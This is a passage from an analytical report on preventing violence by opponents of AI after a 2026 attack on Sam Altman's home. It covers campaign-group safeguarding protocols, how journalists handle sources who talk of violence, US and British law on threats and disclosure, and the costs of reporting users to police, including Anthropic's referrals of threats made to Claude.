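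The boy in the 1997 attack had asked the principal for help with the bullying, and the school stepped in. Things improved for a while and then got worse. When he asked again, the principal advised him to ignore the bullies, and he began to feel that the bullying would never end. The first response may have been good, but nobody checked whether the improvement had lasted.

The person who reported the worry also needs an answer, even if it is only that someone has spoken to the member concerned, because members who hear nothing may decide that reporting is pointless. Campus Safety's *4 Interventions for Campus Violence Prevention* calls for consistent follow-through that protects the reporter and respects the privacy of the person reported.

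The Secret Service advises units to stop managing a case when appropriate, and a group should do the same. Otherwise, someone who had a bad month could remain under suspicion for years. The Secret Service also recommends that teams meet regularly to work through invented scenarios, even when they have no active cases.

### Pause AI's safeguarding protocol

Pause AI's *Safeguarding Protocol* already contains much of this procedure. It covers the group's events, Discord server and other online spaces. The table shows how well the version online in June 2026, two months after the attack on Altman's home, is suited to dealing with a member who may be dangerous to people outside the group.

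| Clause | What it provides | Use in a case of possible violence |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Designated contact | A named contact, and a deputy at events lasting more than a day | Good, but it does not settle who answers online reports when the contact is away. |
| 3. Outside route | An external adviser for complaints about the contact or the leadership | The adviser is still "to be confirmed", although the clause requires the route to exist at all times. |
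| 4. Minors | No private one-to-one messages with under-18s unless a parent knows | A friend who wants to question a worrying 17-year-old has to involve a parent. |
| 5. Signs of concern | Four descriptions of people who are suffering or at risk | No sign concerns violence towards outsiders. |
| 6. Reporting | Emergency services first, a written account in the person's own words, no amateur investigation | Strong, and usable as it stands. |
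| 7. Responses | Seven steps, from an informal talk to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities | The right range, but nobody has the job of staying in touch after a ban. |
| 8. Interim measures | Restrictions or suspension during a review, without any finding of fault | Well suited to an ambiguous remark. |
| 9. Sharing information | Disclosure to police, child protection services and platforms | The list omits other campaign groups and the person at risk. |
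| 10. Records | Restricted storage, with the reasons for each decision | Good. |
| 11–12. Support | A later check on the person affected, and protection for honest reporters | The follow-up does not extend to the member who caused the worry. |
| 13. Discord | Moderators pass concerns on and remove harmful content promptly | Moderators have no instruction to save the content first. |
| 16. Training | Organisers read the protocol, with a review every year or after a serious incident | Reading is not practice. |

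The fifth clause matters most, because a moderator is unlikely to pass on something he does not recognise as a concern. Pause AI lists people who disclose harm, show distress or sudden changes in behaviour, suffer harassment, or seem vulnerable. "Sudden changes in behaviour" could describe someone moving towards an attack, but a reader would naturally take it to mean a victim. Pause AI's *Code of Conduct* prohibits threats in the group's spaces. That rule would apply to a member who threatens someone there, but it might not cover one who tells a friend in private what he intends to do. Adding a line to the fifth clause would fill most of the gap, for example: "Speaks of harming someone outside the group, asks about a person's movements, praises an attacker, or says that he alone must act."

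Two other changes would be just as easy. The thirteenth clause could require moderators to save a message before they remove it, which would also have prevented the deletions that began after Moreno-Gama's ban. The sixth clause could let people report anonymously. Pause AI already had an anonymous feedback form in April 2025, though the protocol does not mention it, and the Secret Service says research shows that anonymous or confidential options increase reporting. Anonymous reporters are harder to question, so the group should still encourage people to give their names.

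Pause AI tells chapter leaders to ask open questions and avoid closed ones, such as whether somebody was assaulted. This is good advice for hearing a victim, whose account a leading question might distort, but it needs a small exception. When a person may be planning violence, somebody eventually has to ask them directly whether they are.

Pause AI's separate American organisation relies more on prevention. In a statement on the Kirchner case, reproduced with WIRED's report on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said that its volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence and that it turns away protest signs that could suggest violence, including pictures of blood. The signed commitment makes it easier for an organiser to begin a difficult conversation, but it does not cover people who merely join an open server.

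### An invented case

In an imaginary case, Owen joined a campaign group's server eight months ago. One evening he writes in its busiest channel, "Would I get banned for talking about violence?" The others had been discussing a film, so nothing in the conversation had prompted the question. Karl, a moderator, saves the question, the 20 messages before it, the time and the account number instead of quoting the rule. He replies that the group rejects violence and that someone will be in touch, then writes to Ruth, the responsible person. She is abroad and asleep, so Ines, her deputy, takes the case.

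The question contains no target, plan or date, so Ines doesn't treat it as an emergency. She cannot tell why he asked, so she treats it as a cause for concern and reads his other posts on the server. Until a month ago he wrote mostly about letters to politicians. Since then he has been posting at three in the morning about one executive.

Marta, who used to work on those letters with Owen, agrees to phone him while Ines stays within reach. She tells him that his message worried her and that she can't keep a secret if someone might get hurt. Owen says he lost his job five weeks ago, thinks about the executive most of the day and has imagined hitting him. He says he has no plan, no weapon and no date in mind, and that he thought about suicide last month but not since.

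Marta and Ines decide against a ban. Owen agrees to stay out of the public channels for two weeks but keeps working on the letters, and Marta will ring him every three days. He lets her tell his sister, who goes with him to a doctor, and Marta gives him the number of a crisis line. Ines writes down what Owen said and why she has not called the police. She also writes that she would call them if he asked about the executive's movements, said goodbye, or missed a call and nobody could explain why.

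On the ninth day Owen misses a call. Ines rings his sister, who says he is asleep after his first shift in a new job. A month later he is sleeping normally and arguing about films again. Ines arranges one last call for the end of his trial period at work and closes the case after it.

Suppose Owen had instead told Marta that the executive was speaking in his city in ten days and that he meant to go and "make him listen". He would have given a target, a place and a date, so Ines would have called the police that evening, even though he had not mentioned a weapon.

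### How the same case could go wrong

If Karl had only quoted the rule, Owen would have learned to ask his question somewhere else, and the group would not have found out about his job, his nights or the executive. Because giving a warning feels like taking action, moderators can drop a case without looking into it, as may have happened with Moreno-Gama.

A volunteer might also have decided to investigate alone, setting up a false account and pretending to share Owen's anger to see how far he would go. That might have pushed Owen into saying more than he meant, as undercover agents may have done in some of the Islamic State cases. It could also have put the volunteer in danger, and the police would later have struggled to tell which ideas were Owen's. People who investigate online can also identify the wrong person.

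Other members might have mocked Owen in the channel or posted his question on social media. Netsafe counts pile-ons, in which many people turn on one member, as a warning sign of conflict in a group. A search for Owen's name might then bring up an accusation of violence even if he was harmless. If he was not harmless, he would have another humiliation to resent and no friends left in the group. Sometimes a group has to name a person publicly, as Stop AI did when Kirchner disappeared, but it should then keep campaigning out of the statement. Stop AI ended its plea to him with a slogan about winning, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that he might attack them.

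The hardest problem to avoid is that nobody sees everything a person writes. A man who killed two pupils at his former high school in December 2017 had worried users of an online forum in 2012 by threatening to attack his school. In 2016 federal investigators spoke to him about remarks he had made in a chat room, and a relative told them that he was troubled and liked to make outlandish statements. He also upset users of a forum by praising an earlier school attack. Each of these groups had a reason to worry, but could dismiss what it had seen without knowing about the others.

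Campaign groups can reduce this problem if the people responsible in each group have one another's contact details. They should share specific worries about an account, with the saved message attached, and leave out rumours and medical details. A shared blacklist would be a mistake, because people would end up on it for being rude or for belonging to the wrong faction. Data protection law may also limit what European groups can pass on, so they should get legal advice in advance. If Stop AI's moderators had emailed Pause AI's about Moreno-Gama, somebody could have read his question about bans alongside the message that got him a warning. Neither message is known to have mentioned a target, so the sensible response would have been to talk to him.

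## What podcasters and journalists can do when a source talks of violence

Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, a CNN report, says that, according to Stop AI, Moreno-Gama stopped posting on the group's server after it answered his question by telling him that speaking about violence would get him banned. Reporters for the podcast The Last Invention, who had seen the same question, did talk to him about violence and asked what he meant.

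People talk of violence to interviewers because interviewers listen and often promise to keep a source's name secret. Many people who know about corruption would stay silent without that promise, and reporters who cover gangs or militias may be in danger if those groups take them for police informers. But the promise can also make interviewers feel bound to keep quiet when they are the only ones who have heard of a planned attack.

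### What the codes leave open

The Society of Professional Journalists advises American reporters to minimise harm, and to be cautious about making promises but keep the ones they make. It does not say which duty takes priority when keeping a promise could lead to someone's death. Britain's National Union of Journalists expects members to protect the identity of anyone who gives them information in confidence, and its code lists no exception for violence.

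The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers reveal what a client said to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. Lawyers have a stricter duty of confidentiality than journalists, so it would be odd for a podcaster to keep the same kind of information secret.

Newsroom policies deal mostly with whether to promise a source anonymity. The Associated Press grants it only for information that is vital to a story, not for opinion, and a manager must know who the source is. A guest explaining why he might support killing someone is offering opinion, so he would probably not get a pseudonym under that rule. Podcasts about people's beliefs often grant one anyway, because the guest would not speak otherwise.

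### The law in the United States

American law doesn't generally require journalists to warn a possible victim or tell the police about a future crime. Many states make an exception for therapists because of their relationship with the patient, but no court appears to have extended it to reporters. Someone who adds to the danger can still be liable, however. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station after teenagers, racing to catch its disc jockey for a prize, forced another driver off the road and killed him. A host who dared a guest to prove that he was serious would be in a much weaker legal position than one who kept quiet about a threat.

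The US federal offence of misprision of felony punishes people who know of a federal felony and hide it. It covers only crimes already committed, and courts require an active step to conceal them, so silence is not enough. Deleting a source's messages or lying to an agent might count as such a step. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 is stricter and makes it an offence to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that might help prevent an act of terrorism.

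About 40 American states have shield laws, which limit the power of courts to make journalists name their sources or hand over unpublished material. These laws do not stop a journalist from choosing to disclose that information. In Texas, where Moreno-Gama lived, a court can make a journalist name a source in a criminal case if doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

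Protection is weaker in federal court. The Supreme Court ruled in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that reporters have no constitutional right to refuse to testify to a grand jury about crimes they have seen. Josh Wolf, a video blogger, spent 226 days in federal custody in 2006 and 2007 for refusing to give a grand jury his footage of a San Francisco protest, although California has one of the strongest shield laws in the country. Both sides in the Moreno-Gama case might want any unaired parts of the podcast interview, which recorded his state of mind ten weeks before the attack. State prosecutors probably could not force the producers to hand over this material, but his own lawyers might be able to if they persuaded a judge that it would help his defence.

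Breaking a promise of anonymity also has legal risks. In 1982 two Minnesota newspapers named Dan Cohen, a campaign adviser, as a source after their reporters had promised him anonymity, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the First Amendment did not protect the papers from his lawsuit, and he eventually won $200,000. A court would surely have less sympathy for a source who sued a reporter for warning his intended victim, but the case is a good reason to word promises carefully.

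### What to agree before recording

An interviewer can promise not to publish a source's name and say plainly that this is not a promise to keep it secret from everyone. He could say, for example, "I won't use your name. If I come to think that someone is going to get hurt, I may have to tell somebody." University researchers who interview people about crime commonly put a similar limit in their consent forms.

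Some sources who hear that sentence will hold back the most important thing, and the interviewer will lose a quotation. But a source who still talks about a plan has accepted that the interviewer may pass it on, and may even want that. The interviewer should also learn the source's real name, where he lives and whom to call if he seems unwell, because it is hard to act quickly on a warning about an anonymous account.

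### Questions that separate opinion from intent

The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), which contains the recording of the January interview, shows how easily a good interviewer can miss what matters. The host, Andy Mills, said openly that he was working on a story about political violence. He raised the message about "Luigi-ing" chief executives and asked specifically about killing Altman, which many interviewers would have avoided. But his wording often made it easy to give reassuring answers.

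| What Mills asked | Difficulty | A question that would reveal more |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the guest was "essentially being provocative" in the "Luigi-ing" message | It supplies an innocent explanation, and the guest only has to agree. | "What did you mean by it?" |
| Whether he didn't "really think it would be wise" to kill Altman | It expects a "no", and it asks about tactics. | "Have you ever thought about doing it yourself?" |
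| Whether violence was "on the table" if the industry kept going | It concerns what people in general should do. | "What would you do, and when?" |

Mills raised the third subject after his guest had said that peaceful means must be exhausted before anyone considers violence. Most people who say this mean it as moderation, but a desperate person may decide that the condition has been met. A useful follow-up is to ask how the source would know that peaceful means had run out and what he would do next. An answer such as "I'd probably give up and move to the country" is much less worrying than one that names a date.

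Because a guest is also performing for the audience, some of these questions are better asked after the recording stops. The same limit on secrecy still applies then. The published interview was edited, so Mills may have asked more than listeners heard.

### Whom to consult, and when to break the promise

If the answers are still worrying, the interviewer should talk to somebody else that day. An editor who has not met the source is a better judge than a reporter who has spent weeks winning his trust. A media lawyer can explain the state's law, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press runs a free legal hotline for journalists who have no lawyer. Someone trained in threat assessment can say which details matter. All of them can advise without learning the source's name. A two-person podcast needs to find these people before it starts interviewing extremists, because it will not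 be able to find them the same day.

Interviewers should break a promise of confidentiality if they have good reason to think that the source means to kill or seriously injure somebody and that telling someone could help prevent it. They do not need to be certain. A farewell is enough, and so is a named target together with a date, travel or a weapon. Neither admiration for an attacker nor a refusal to condemn violence is enough by itself. When interviewers disclose a threat, they should pass on what the source said and how to find the source, but withhold unrelated notes and the names of other sources.

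Short of going to the police, an interviewer can take steps that break no promise to the source. They can call him again, ask him to tell a relative, or offer to be on the line when he does.

Some reporters will object that if journalists ever go to the police, violent people will stop talking to them and the public will understand less. That loss would be large if reporters passed on every angry remark, but it is much smaller if they disclose only a probable attack and have told their sources in advance that they would.

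### The Last Invention team in January 2026

Mills tells his guest that he will call him "Discord Dan" and asks if that is all right. He makes no other promise in the published recording. He also recalls recognising "Dan" when the authorities released the suspect's name in April, which suggests that the team already knew who he was. Nothing in the recording would have stopped them from consulting someone about him.

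Mills's accounts do not make clear how dangerous he thought his guest was. In the post for Longview Investigations, written after the arrest, he describes Moreno-Gama as one of a small group who believe the time has come to use violence. In the podcast, he says his guest was still unsure how far to go and seemed to back away from what he had posted. If Mills held the first view in January, he had a strong reason to seek advice at once. If he reached it only after the attack, his impression in January was much vaguer, and hindsight has made it seem clearer. He does not say in either account that he would now act differently, or that the team asked anybody for advice at the time.

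Duffy and The Independent's *Sam Altman suspect called for 'Luigi'ing some tech CEOs' months before attack* (2026) both reported the "Luigi-ing" message without addressing whether the podcast team should have passed it on. Much of the public argument was about the language of AI's critics, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some of their ideas "do have consequences".

The team has a reasonable defence. Mills says that many other people were posting such things, and that Moreno-Gama was unusual mainly in agreeing to an interview. He took the message back when Mills asked about it, and he argued for regulation and protest. The police could have done little with a piece of slang and a retraction, and a visit might have frightened or angered a young man who had so far only talked. Reporters who told the police about everyone who spoke like this would mostly be reporting harmless people.

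The team can be criticised whether or not it should have called the police. It had a private message about killing a type of person, its guest would not rule out violence, and it knew his real name. It could have taken any of the smaller steps. He had said on tape that he talked to his parents about AI and that his mother had suggested he join an organisation, so the team could have asked about his family. A second call in February might have reached him around the time he began seeing a psychiatrist. The Independent quotes him counting "podcasts like this" among the peaceful means to try first, yet Longview appears not to have broadcast the interview until after the attack. A call to tell him when it would run would have been courteous and let the team hear how he was.

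This second argument is stronger, though it is a criticism of how the team followed up, not a claim that they could have prevented the attack. Stop AI's members had much more information about Kirchner, and they alerted the police and the AI companies, as *Some key events described in the Atlantic article* recounts.

### Publishing after an attack

The evidence that coverage produces imitators is strongest for suicide. In a 2020 BMJ paper, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled 20 studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the one or two months after news reports of a celebrity's suicide.

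The evidence on mass killings is mixed. Towers and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, estimated that each American mass killing with a gun raised the chance of another for about 13 days, and that every ten led to roughly three more. They inferred this from how the attacks clustered in time and did not measure news coverage. Lankford and Tomek (2018) found no more clustering than chance would produce among mass killings between 2006 and 2013. Copying is also hard to establish in the April 2026 attacks. Somebody shot at the Indianapolis councilman's home three days before the attack on Altman's, too early to have copied it. The second incident at Altman's property came two days after the first, but nobody has shown that it was a copy.

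Few of the mass shooters whom Peterson and colleagues studied had sought fame. Lankford found in 2016 that fame-seeking shooters tended to be younger and to kill and wound more people, though the higher toll may partly reflect that reporters look harder for the motives of the deadliest attackers. Nobody has tested whether coverage encourages attacks on company executives. But admirers of Luigi Mangione use his first name as a verb, and Moreno-Gama did too.

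*Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* (Lankford and Madfis, 2018) proposes that news organisations leave out attackers' names and pictures, including those of past attackers, unless the police are still searching for the person. They would still report the background, the warning signs and the failures to act. Readers lose little under this rule, but the Longview case shows one drawback. Mills connected the arrest with his own interview after hearing the suspect's name, so publishing a name early can bring witnesses forward, though repeating it in every headline for months does not have that benefit.

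Manifestos need a stricter test, because their writers intend them to recruit. In 1995 the New York Times and the Washington Post paid to print Kaczynski's 35,000-word essay at the urging of the FBI and the attorney general. His brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, which led to Kaczynski's arrest the next year. The chance of identifying him was a good reason to publish the whole text, but that reason no longer applies once a writer is in custody. In 2019 five large New Zealand news organisations agreed to limit their reporting of the views of the man who had attacked two Christchurch mosques when he came to court.

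Longview published its edited interview on 16 April, six days after the attack. The episode mentions the list of names and addresses without reading any out, and it reports that safety groups had condemned the violence. But it broadcasts a sentence from the document about leading others by example, and gives the accused several minutes to argue his cause in his own voice. The episode's title calls him "Sam Altman's Attacker", although no court has convicted him. Mills's article for The Free Press, published the same day, avoided that mistake by calling him "the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman".

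A programme can report the same material to help prevent violence. Chin Rodger had long avoided the media for fear of hurting the victims' families, but in Reveal's *Lessons From a Mass Shooter's Mother* she describes what she saw before her son's attack so that other parents might recognise it. A similar episode about Moreno-Gama would have spent less time on his case against AI and more on the private message, the retraction and what a listener could do after hearing either from a friend.

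### What to say to frightened listeners

Hosts who cover AI cannot reassure people by leaving out the danger, because the heads of the companies describe it themselves. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that Altman signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More frightening versions of the danger also attract more viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that a video about a chatbot resorting to blackmail flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it drew ten million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

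Journalists can instead report the danger together with something people can do about it. Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, journalists who take the warnings of AI company staff seriously, argue that coverage that offers only panic can leave people hopeless (*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*, 2026). Research on suicide gives their argument some support. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found in 2010 that Austrian newspaper articles about people who had thought of suicide and got through the crisis were followed by fewer suicides. This was a correlation in one country, and nobody has done an equivalent study on fear of AI.

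A host should explicitly reject violence in the same episode as the frightening claim, since a listener may never hear another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did so in the title of a post, *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. The post quotes Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, saying that no disagreement with Altman or OpenAI could justify the attack. Like a campaign group, a host should reject violence on moral grounds, not only tactical ones.

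Any lawful action suggested to the source should be specific enough to do that week, such as contacting a named committee about a bill it is considering, attending a public hearing on a data center, or joining a protest with a date and an organiser. "Join a group" is weaker advice. Moreno-Gama joined one at his mother's suggestion, but according to Pause AI he never attended an event or worked on a campaign. He could post on a server, but few people there would have noticed a change in him.

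A host who tells thousands of listeners that they may all die will also receive messages from some who cannot sleep, and perhaps from one who has lost faith in peaceful political action. Someone on the programme should read the messages every day, reply to the worrying ones with a question, and know how to act on the answer. American programmes can also give out 988, the national number for people in a suicidal or mental health crisis, at the end of any episode about extinction.

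## When to involve police, companies and clinicians

A campaign group can talk to an angry or frightened member, but it cannot trace him if he disappears, take away his gun or treat psychosis. Police, relatives, clinicians and company security staff can each do some of these things, but the steps that are hardest to undo need the strongest evidence.

### Thresholds for each route

| Route | When to use it | What it can do | What it needs |
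|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | Someone could get hurt before anybody has time to talk to him | Find him, detain him, or take him to hospital | His location, his words, any weapon, any illness or disability |
| Police or FBI tip | He has a target and also a plan, a date, travel or a weapon, or he has threatened violence and vanished | Interview him, seek account records, arrest him if he has broken the law | Names, account numbers, saved messages |
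| Company security team | He has named its staff or asked about their movements without an innocent reason | Warn the person at risk, brief guards, change travel plans | Who is at risk, what he said, a recent photograph |
| Crisis line | He is suicidal or in despair, but not in immediate danger | Talk to him, advise his friends, and in some areas send a crisis team | Very little, and the caller can withhold names |
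| Family member | He has changed for the worse, and the relative is safe and rejects violence | Visit him, take him to a doctor, remove a weapon | What has changed and whom to ring |
| Threat assessment team | Worrying signs continue after a conversation, but there is no emergency | Combine reports from several places and manage the case for months | A dated record, including facts that count against the worry |

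A group can contact police, companies and clinicians at the same time. If a member names an executive, a city and a date, the responsible person should call the police and the company the same evening. In the United States, 911 connects callers to a centre near them, so a volunteer in Ohio who fears for a man in Texas should call the police in the man's town.

The FBI is useful when the person and the target are in different states, but a tip to the FBI alone is not enough. In January 2018 a woman who knew the Parkland gunman gave the FBI's tip line a detailed warning, and staff never passed it to the Miami office. Less than six weeks later he killed 17 people. Anyone who sends a tip should also tell the local police, keep the reference number and call back if nothing happens.

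Threat assessment teams are best suited to worrying but less urgent cases, but they are the hardest kind of help to find. Many American colleges have one, though it may deal only with students and staff. Some counties and states have them too, and the FBI has specialists whom police can consult. A volunteer can ask the local police which teams exist nearby, or a group can pay a private assessor.

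A group that learns of a threat to a company should warn the company by phone or in writing, because guards cannot easily tell a stranger who comes to give a warning, such as the man in Anthropic's lobby, from an attacker. The group should share the facts of that case but not its membership list.

A report to police should give the person's exact words and separate what the caller witnessed from what they heard secondhand. An officer who has never met people worried about AI may find "we'll all be dead in five years" the most alarming line, so the caller should explain that many peaceful people with these worries say this, and say what is different about this person. If the person is autistic or psychotic, the caller should say so, describe what calms them and ask for officers with crisis training.

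### Incitement and threats

Most disturbing things people write in these groups are legal in the United States. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge on the government. It held that the state can punish someone for advocating violence only if he means to produce imminent lawless action and his words are likely to produce it. Four years later the court protected a demonstrator who had talked of taking the street "later", because he was not urging anyone to act at once. A post saying that people will have to burn data centers one day is therefore probably protected, but urging an angry crowd at a company's door to break in now probably is not.

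Threats follow a different rule, because a true threat is illegal even if nobody intends to carry it out. Whether a remark counts as a true threat depends on its context. In 1966 Robert Watts told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court called this political exaggeration because it was conditional and the listeners had laughed. In August 2026 a man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". He attached no condition and claimed to have the weapon already, so his remark looks more like a threat than Watts's did.

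Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors in threat cases must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others could take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, some of them menacing, and maintained that he had not understood how they would seem to her. If a moderator tells a member that his posts are frightening people and keeps a record of the warning, it is harder for him to claim later that he didn't know.

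A Florida case may test how threat law applies when someone appears to be writing only to a chatbot. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a woman allegedly told Claude in September that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a state law on written threats, but she has not been convicted. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary". If she believed that nobody would read the conversation, her lawyers can argue that she was not reckless about frightening anyone.

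These rules limit what the government may punish. They do not stop a group from banning a member for lawful speech or stop officers from talking to someone. A volunteer may report lawful speech to the police as long as the report is honest. A moderator doesn't need to decide whether a message is a crime before passing it on, because legal speech can still be a warning behavior.

### What platforms may disclose

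The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops online services from giving the government the contents of private messages without a warrant or similar order. A service may, but doesn't have to, disclose messages related to an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Police can also require a service to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, so a volunteer who reports a Discord user should give the police the account number and ask them to have the records preserved.

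Volunteers who received a message or had open access to it can generally give the police their own copies. This is often faster than waiting for the platform, and it lets the police see the surrounding conversation.

Courts have not settled how the act applies to conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's privacy policy, as Constantin quotes it, allows disclosure that the company believes is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. In the rifle case, the company gave the police the user's identity but withheld his messages, citing its policy. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), the company told the police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". Without the messages, officers could not check whether he had written this or an employee had inferred it. Disclosing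 a user's identity without his messages exposes him to a police visit while giving officers little evidence for judging whether he is dangerous.

### Therapists and gun orders

American therapists' duty to protect other people originated in a California case. In 1969 a Berkeley student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Under later California law, the duty arises when a patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable person, and the therapist can meet it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

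States differ on whether therapists have a duty to warn. The Texas Supreme Court declined to impose one in 1999, but Texas law permits therapists to tell the police or medical staff when they think injury is probable and imminent. A psychiatrist in Texas, Moreno-Gama's home state, who learned of a plan could therefore have reported it but would not have had to.

Privacy law restricts what clinicians can disclose, but it does not stop them from receiving information. A friend or parent can ring a psychiatrist's office and leave a message about what the patient has been saying, even if the staff will not confirm that he is a patient. In 2004 a California appeal court held that a threat reported to a therapist by the patient's family could trigger the duty to protect. Since patients often tell friends what they do not tell doctors, this call may be the most valuable thing a volunteer can do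 for someone who is ill. California police and authorised clinicians can also hold a person for up to 72 hours if a mental disorder makes him dangerous to himself or others, but fear of AI is not a mental disorder.

A gun violence restraining order lets a California judge temporarily stop someone from having guns or ammunition, without a criminal charge. The state created these orders after the 2014 attack near Santa Barbara by Chin Rodger's son. Police, close relatives, housemates, employers and some colleagues and teachers can apply. A fellow campaigner usually can't, but can take the evidence to the police or the family. An emergency order lasts up to 21 days. After a hearing where the person can contest the evidence, a judge can extend it for one to five years.

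A 2019 study by Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 California cases in which people sought these orders because they feared a mass shooting. None of the feared shootings had happened, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have happened without the orders. The orders do not restrict weapons other than guns. Texas has no such procedure, and in 2025 it barred its courts from enforcing other states' orders.

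### Britain's Prevent programme

In Britain, people worried about someone's extremism can refer that person to an official programme called Prevent. Since 2015, teachers, doctors, council staff and other public employees have had a legal duty to help stop people being drawn into terrorism, which they do largely through these referrals. Volunteers in a campaign group have no such duty, but they can make referrals too. Police screen the referrals, and a local panel called Channel offers support such as mentoring, which the person can refuse.

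Prevent received 8,778 referrals in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, then a record. Officials had identified no ideology in more than half of them, and children aged 11 to 15 made up over a third. Channel took on about 17% of the people referred. Some of the others got help elsewhere, so not all of their referrals were mistakes, but the figures illustrate how a duty to report produces referrals. A teacher may face a public inquiry for failing to refer an attacker but faces no penalty for referring a harmless boy.

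More referrals have not prevented serious misses. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024 had been referred three times between 2019 and 2021. Officials closed the case each time, and a later review found that they had given too much weight to the absence of a clear ideology. Officials could easily make the same mistake with someone whose fear of AI fits no familiar category. In 2021 Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism law, drew attention to the "staggeringly high" number of autistic people among those referred.

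Prevent lets a worried person in Britain reach trained staff who do more than investigate crimes, an advantage that American volunteers lack. The British record suggests that such a service works better when people report a specific change in someone's behavior than when institutions report because they fear blame for saying nothing.

### The costs of reporting too readily

On 2 December 2026, police in Namyangju, near Seoul, raided the home of a man in his forties who had told Claude in November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision, says that Anthropic gave his message and details to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. According to local media, a tactical unit was present in case of an emergency. Police found nothing dangerous and closed the case.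 They said he had apparently been joking after the chatbot's answers frustrated him.

Each organisation had a defensible reason for acting, since none could be sure that he was joking. But the raid came at least two days after the threat, and he was across the Pacific from the building he had named. An emergency would have required faster action, and if the case could wait that long, there was time to phone him or make an ordinary visit. The published accounts do not mention anyone trying either. When a report passes from a company to a federal agency to a foreign police force, each recipient has a reason to take the previous one's concern seriously, even though nobody in the chain may have spoken to the person.

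Anthropic made at least nine reports to San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its staff or offices, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard. Five were about messages sent to Claude or customer support. In all five cases, Anthropic gave police identifying details, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

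- In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. The security employee found a history of violence and thought the threat credible. The man said later that Anthropic had done what it was supposed to do.
- In July a user threatened to bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported it the next day, and its analyst told police he did not think the threat credible, partly because no attack had occurred. If the threat had been real, the report would have come too late.
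- The man with the rifle said in August that he had been "just fucking around". The employee who reported him was not worried for his own safety but wanted a record of the incident.

The Oklahoma report is the easiest to justify, because an employee checked the man's past before judging the threat. Wanting documentation is a weaker reason to involve armed officers, since the company could have kept its own record and contacted the user first.

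Unnecessary police contact does more harm to people with mental illness or autism. James Livingston's 2016 review estimated that about one in four people with a mental disorder had been arrested at some time. The Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings since 2015 suggests that about a fifth of those killed showed signs of mental illness. Neither figure measures the risk of a single welfare visit, which usually ends without injury. But calls about a threat of violence are among the more dangerous, because officers arrive expecting a weapon.

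Autistic people may avoid eye contact, take questions literally or fail to follow a shouted order, and an officer can mistake any of these for evasion or defiance. In a 2017 American study, Julianna Rava and colleagues found that police had stopped and questioned about 20% of autistic young people by the age of 21 and arrested nearly 5%. In 2020 a mother in Salt Lake City called 911 for help with her 13-year-old autistic son, who was in crisis, and an officer shot and badly wounded him. Crisis training improves officers' knowledge and attitudes, but reviews have found little evidence that it reduces injuries.

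Futurism reported similar objections after OpenAI disclosed that it might refer users' conversations to the police, including the worry that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse. Futurism also raised the possibility of "swatting", in which someone makes threats in a victim's name to send police to the victim's home. Before reporting a message, a campaign group should therefore check that the account belongs to the person it intends to name, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

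### Warnings about anti-tech extremism

In May 2026 the press reported warnings from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and other law enforcement agencies about violence by opponents of technology. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), an automatically generated summary of that coverage, describes concern about large protests and violent extremism aimed at AI and data centers, particularly in cities such as New York. The summary contains no evidence for the suggestion in some headlines that criticising AI could now put a person on a watchlist.

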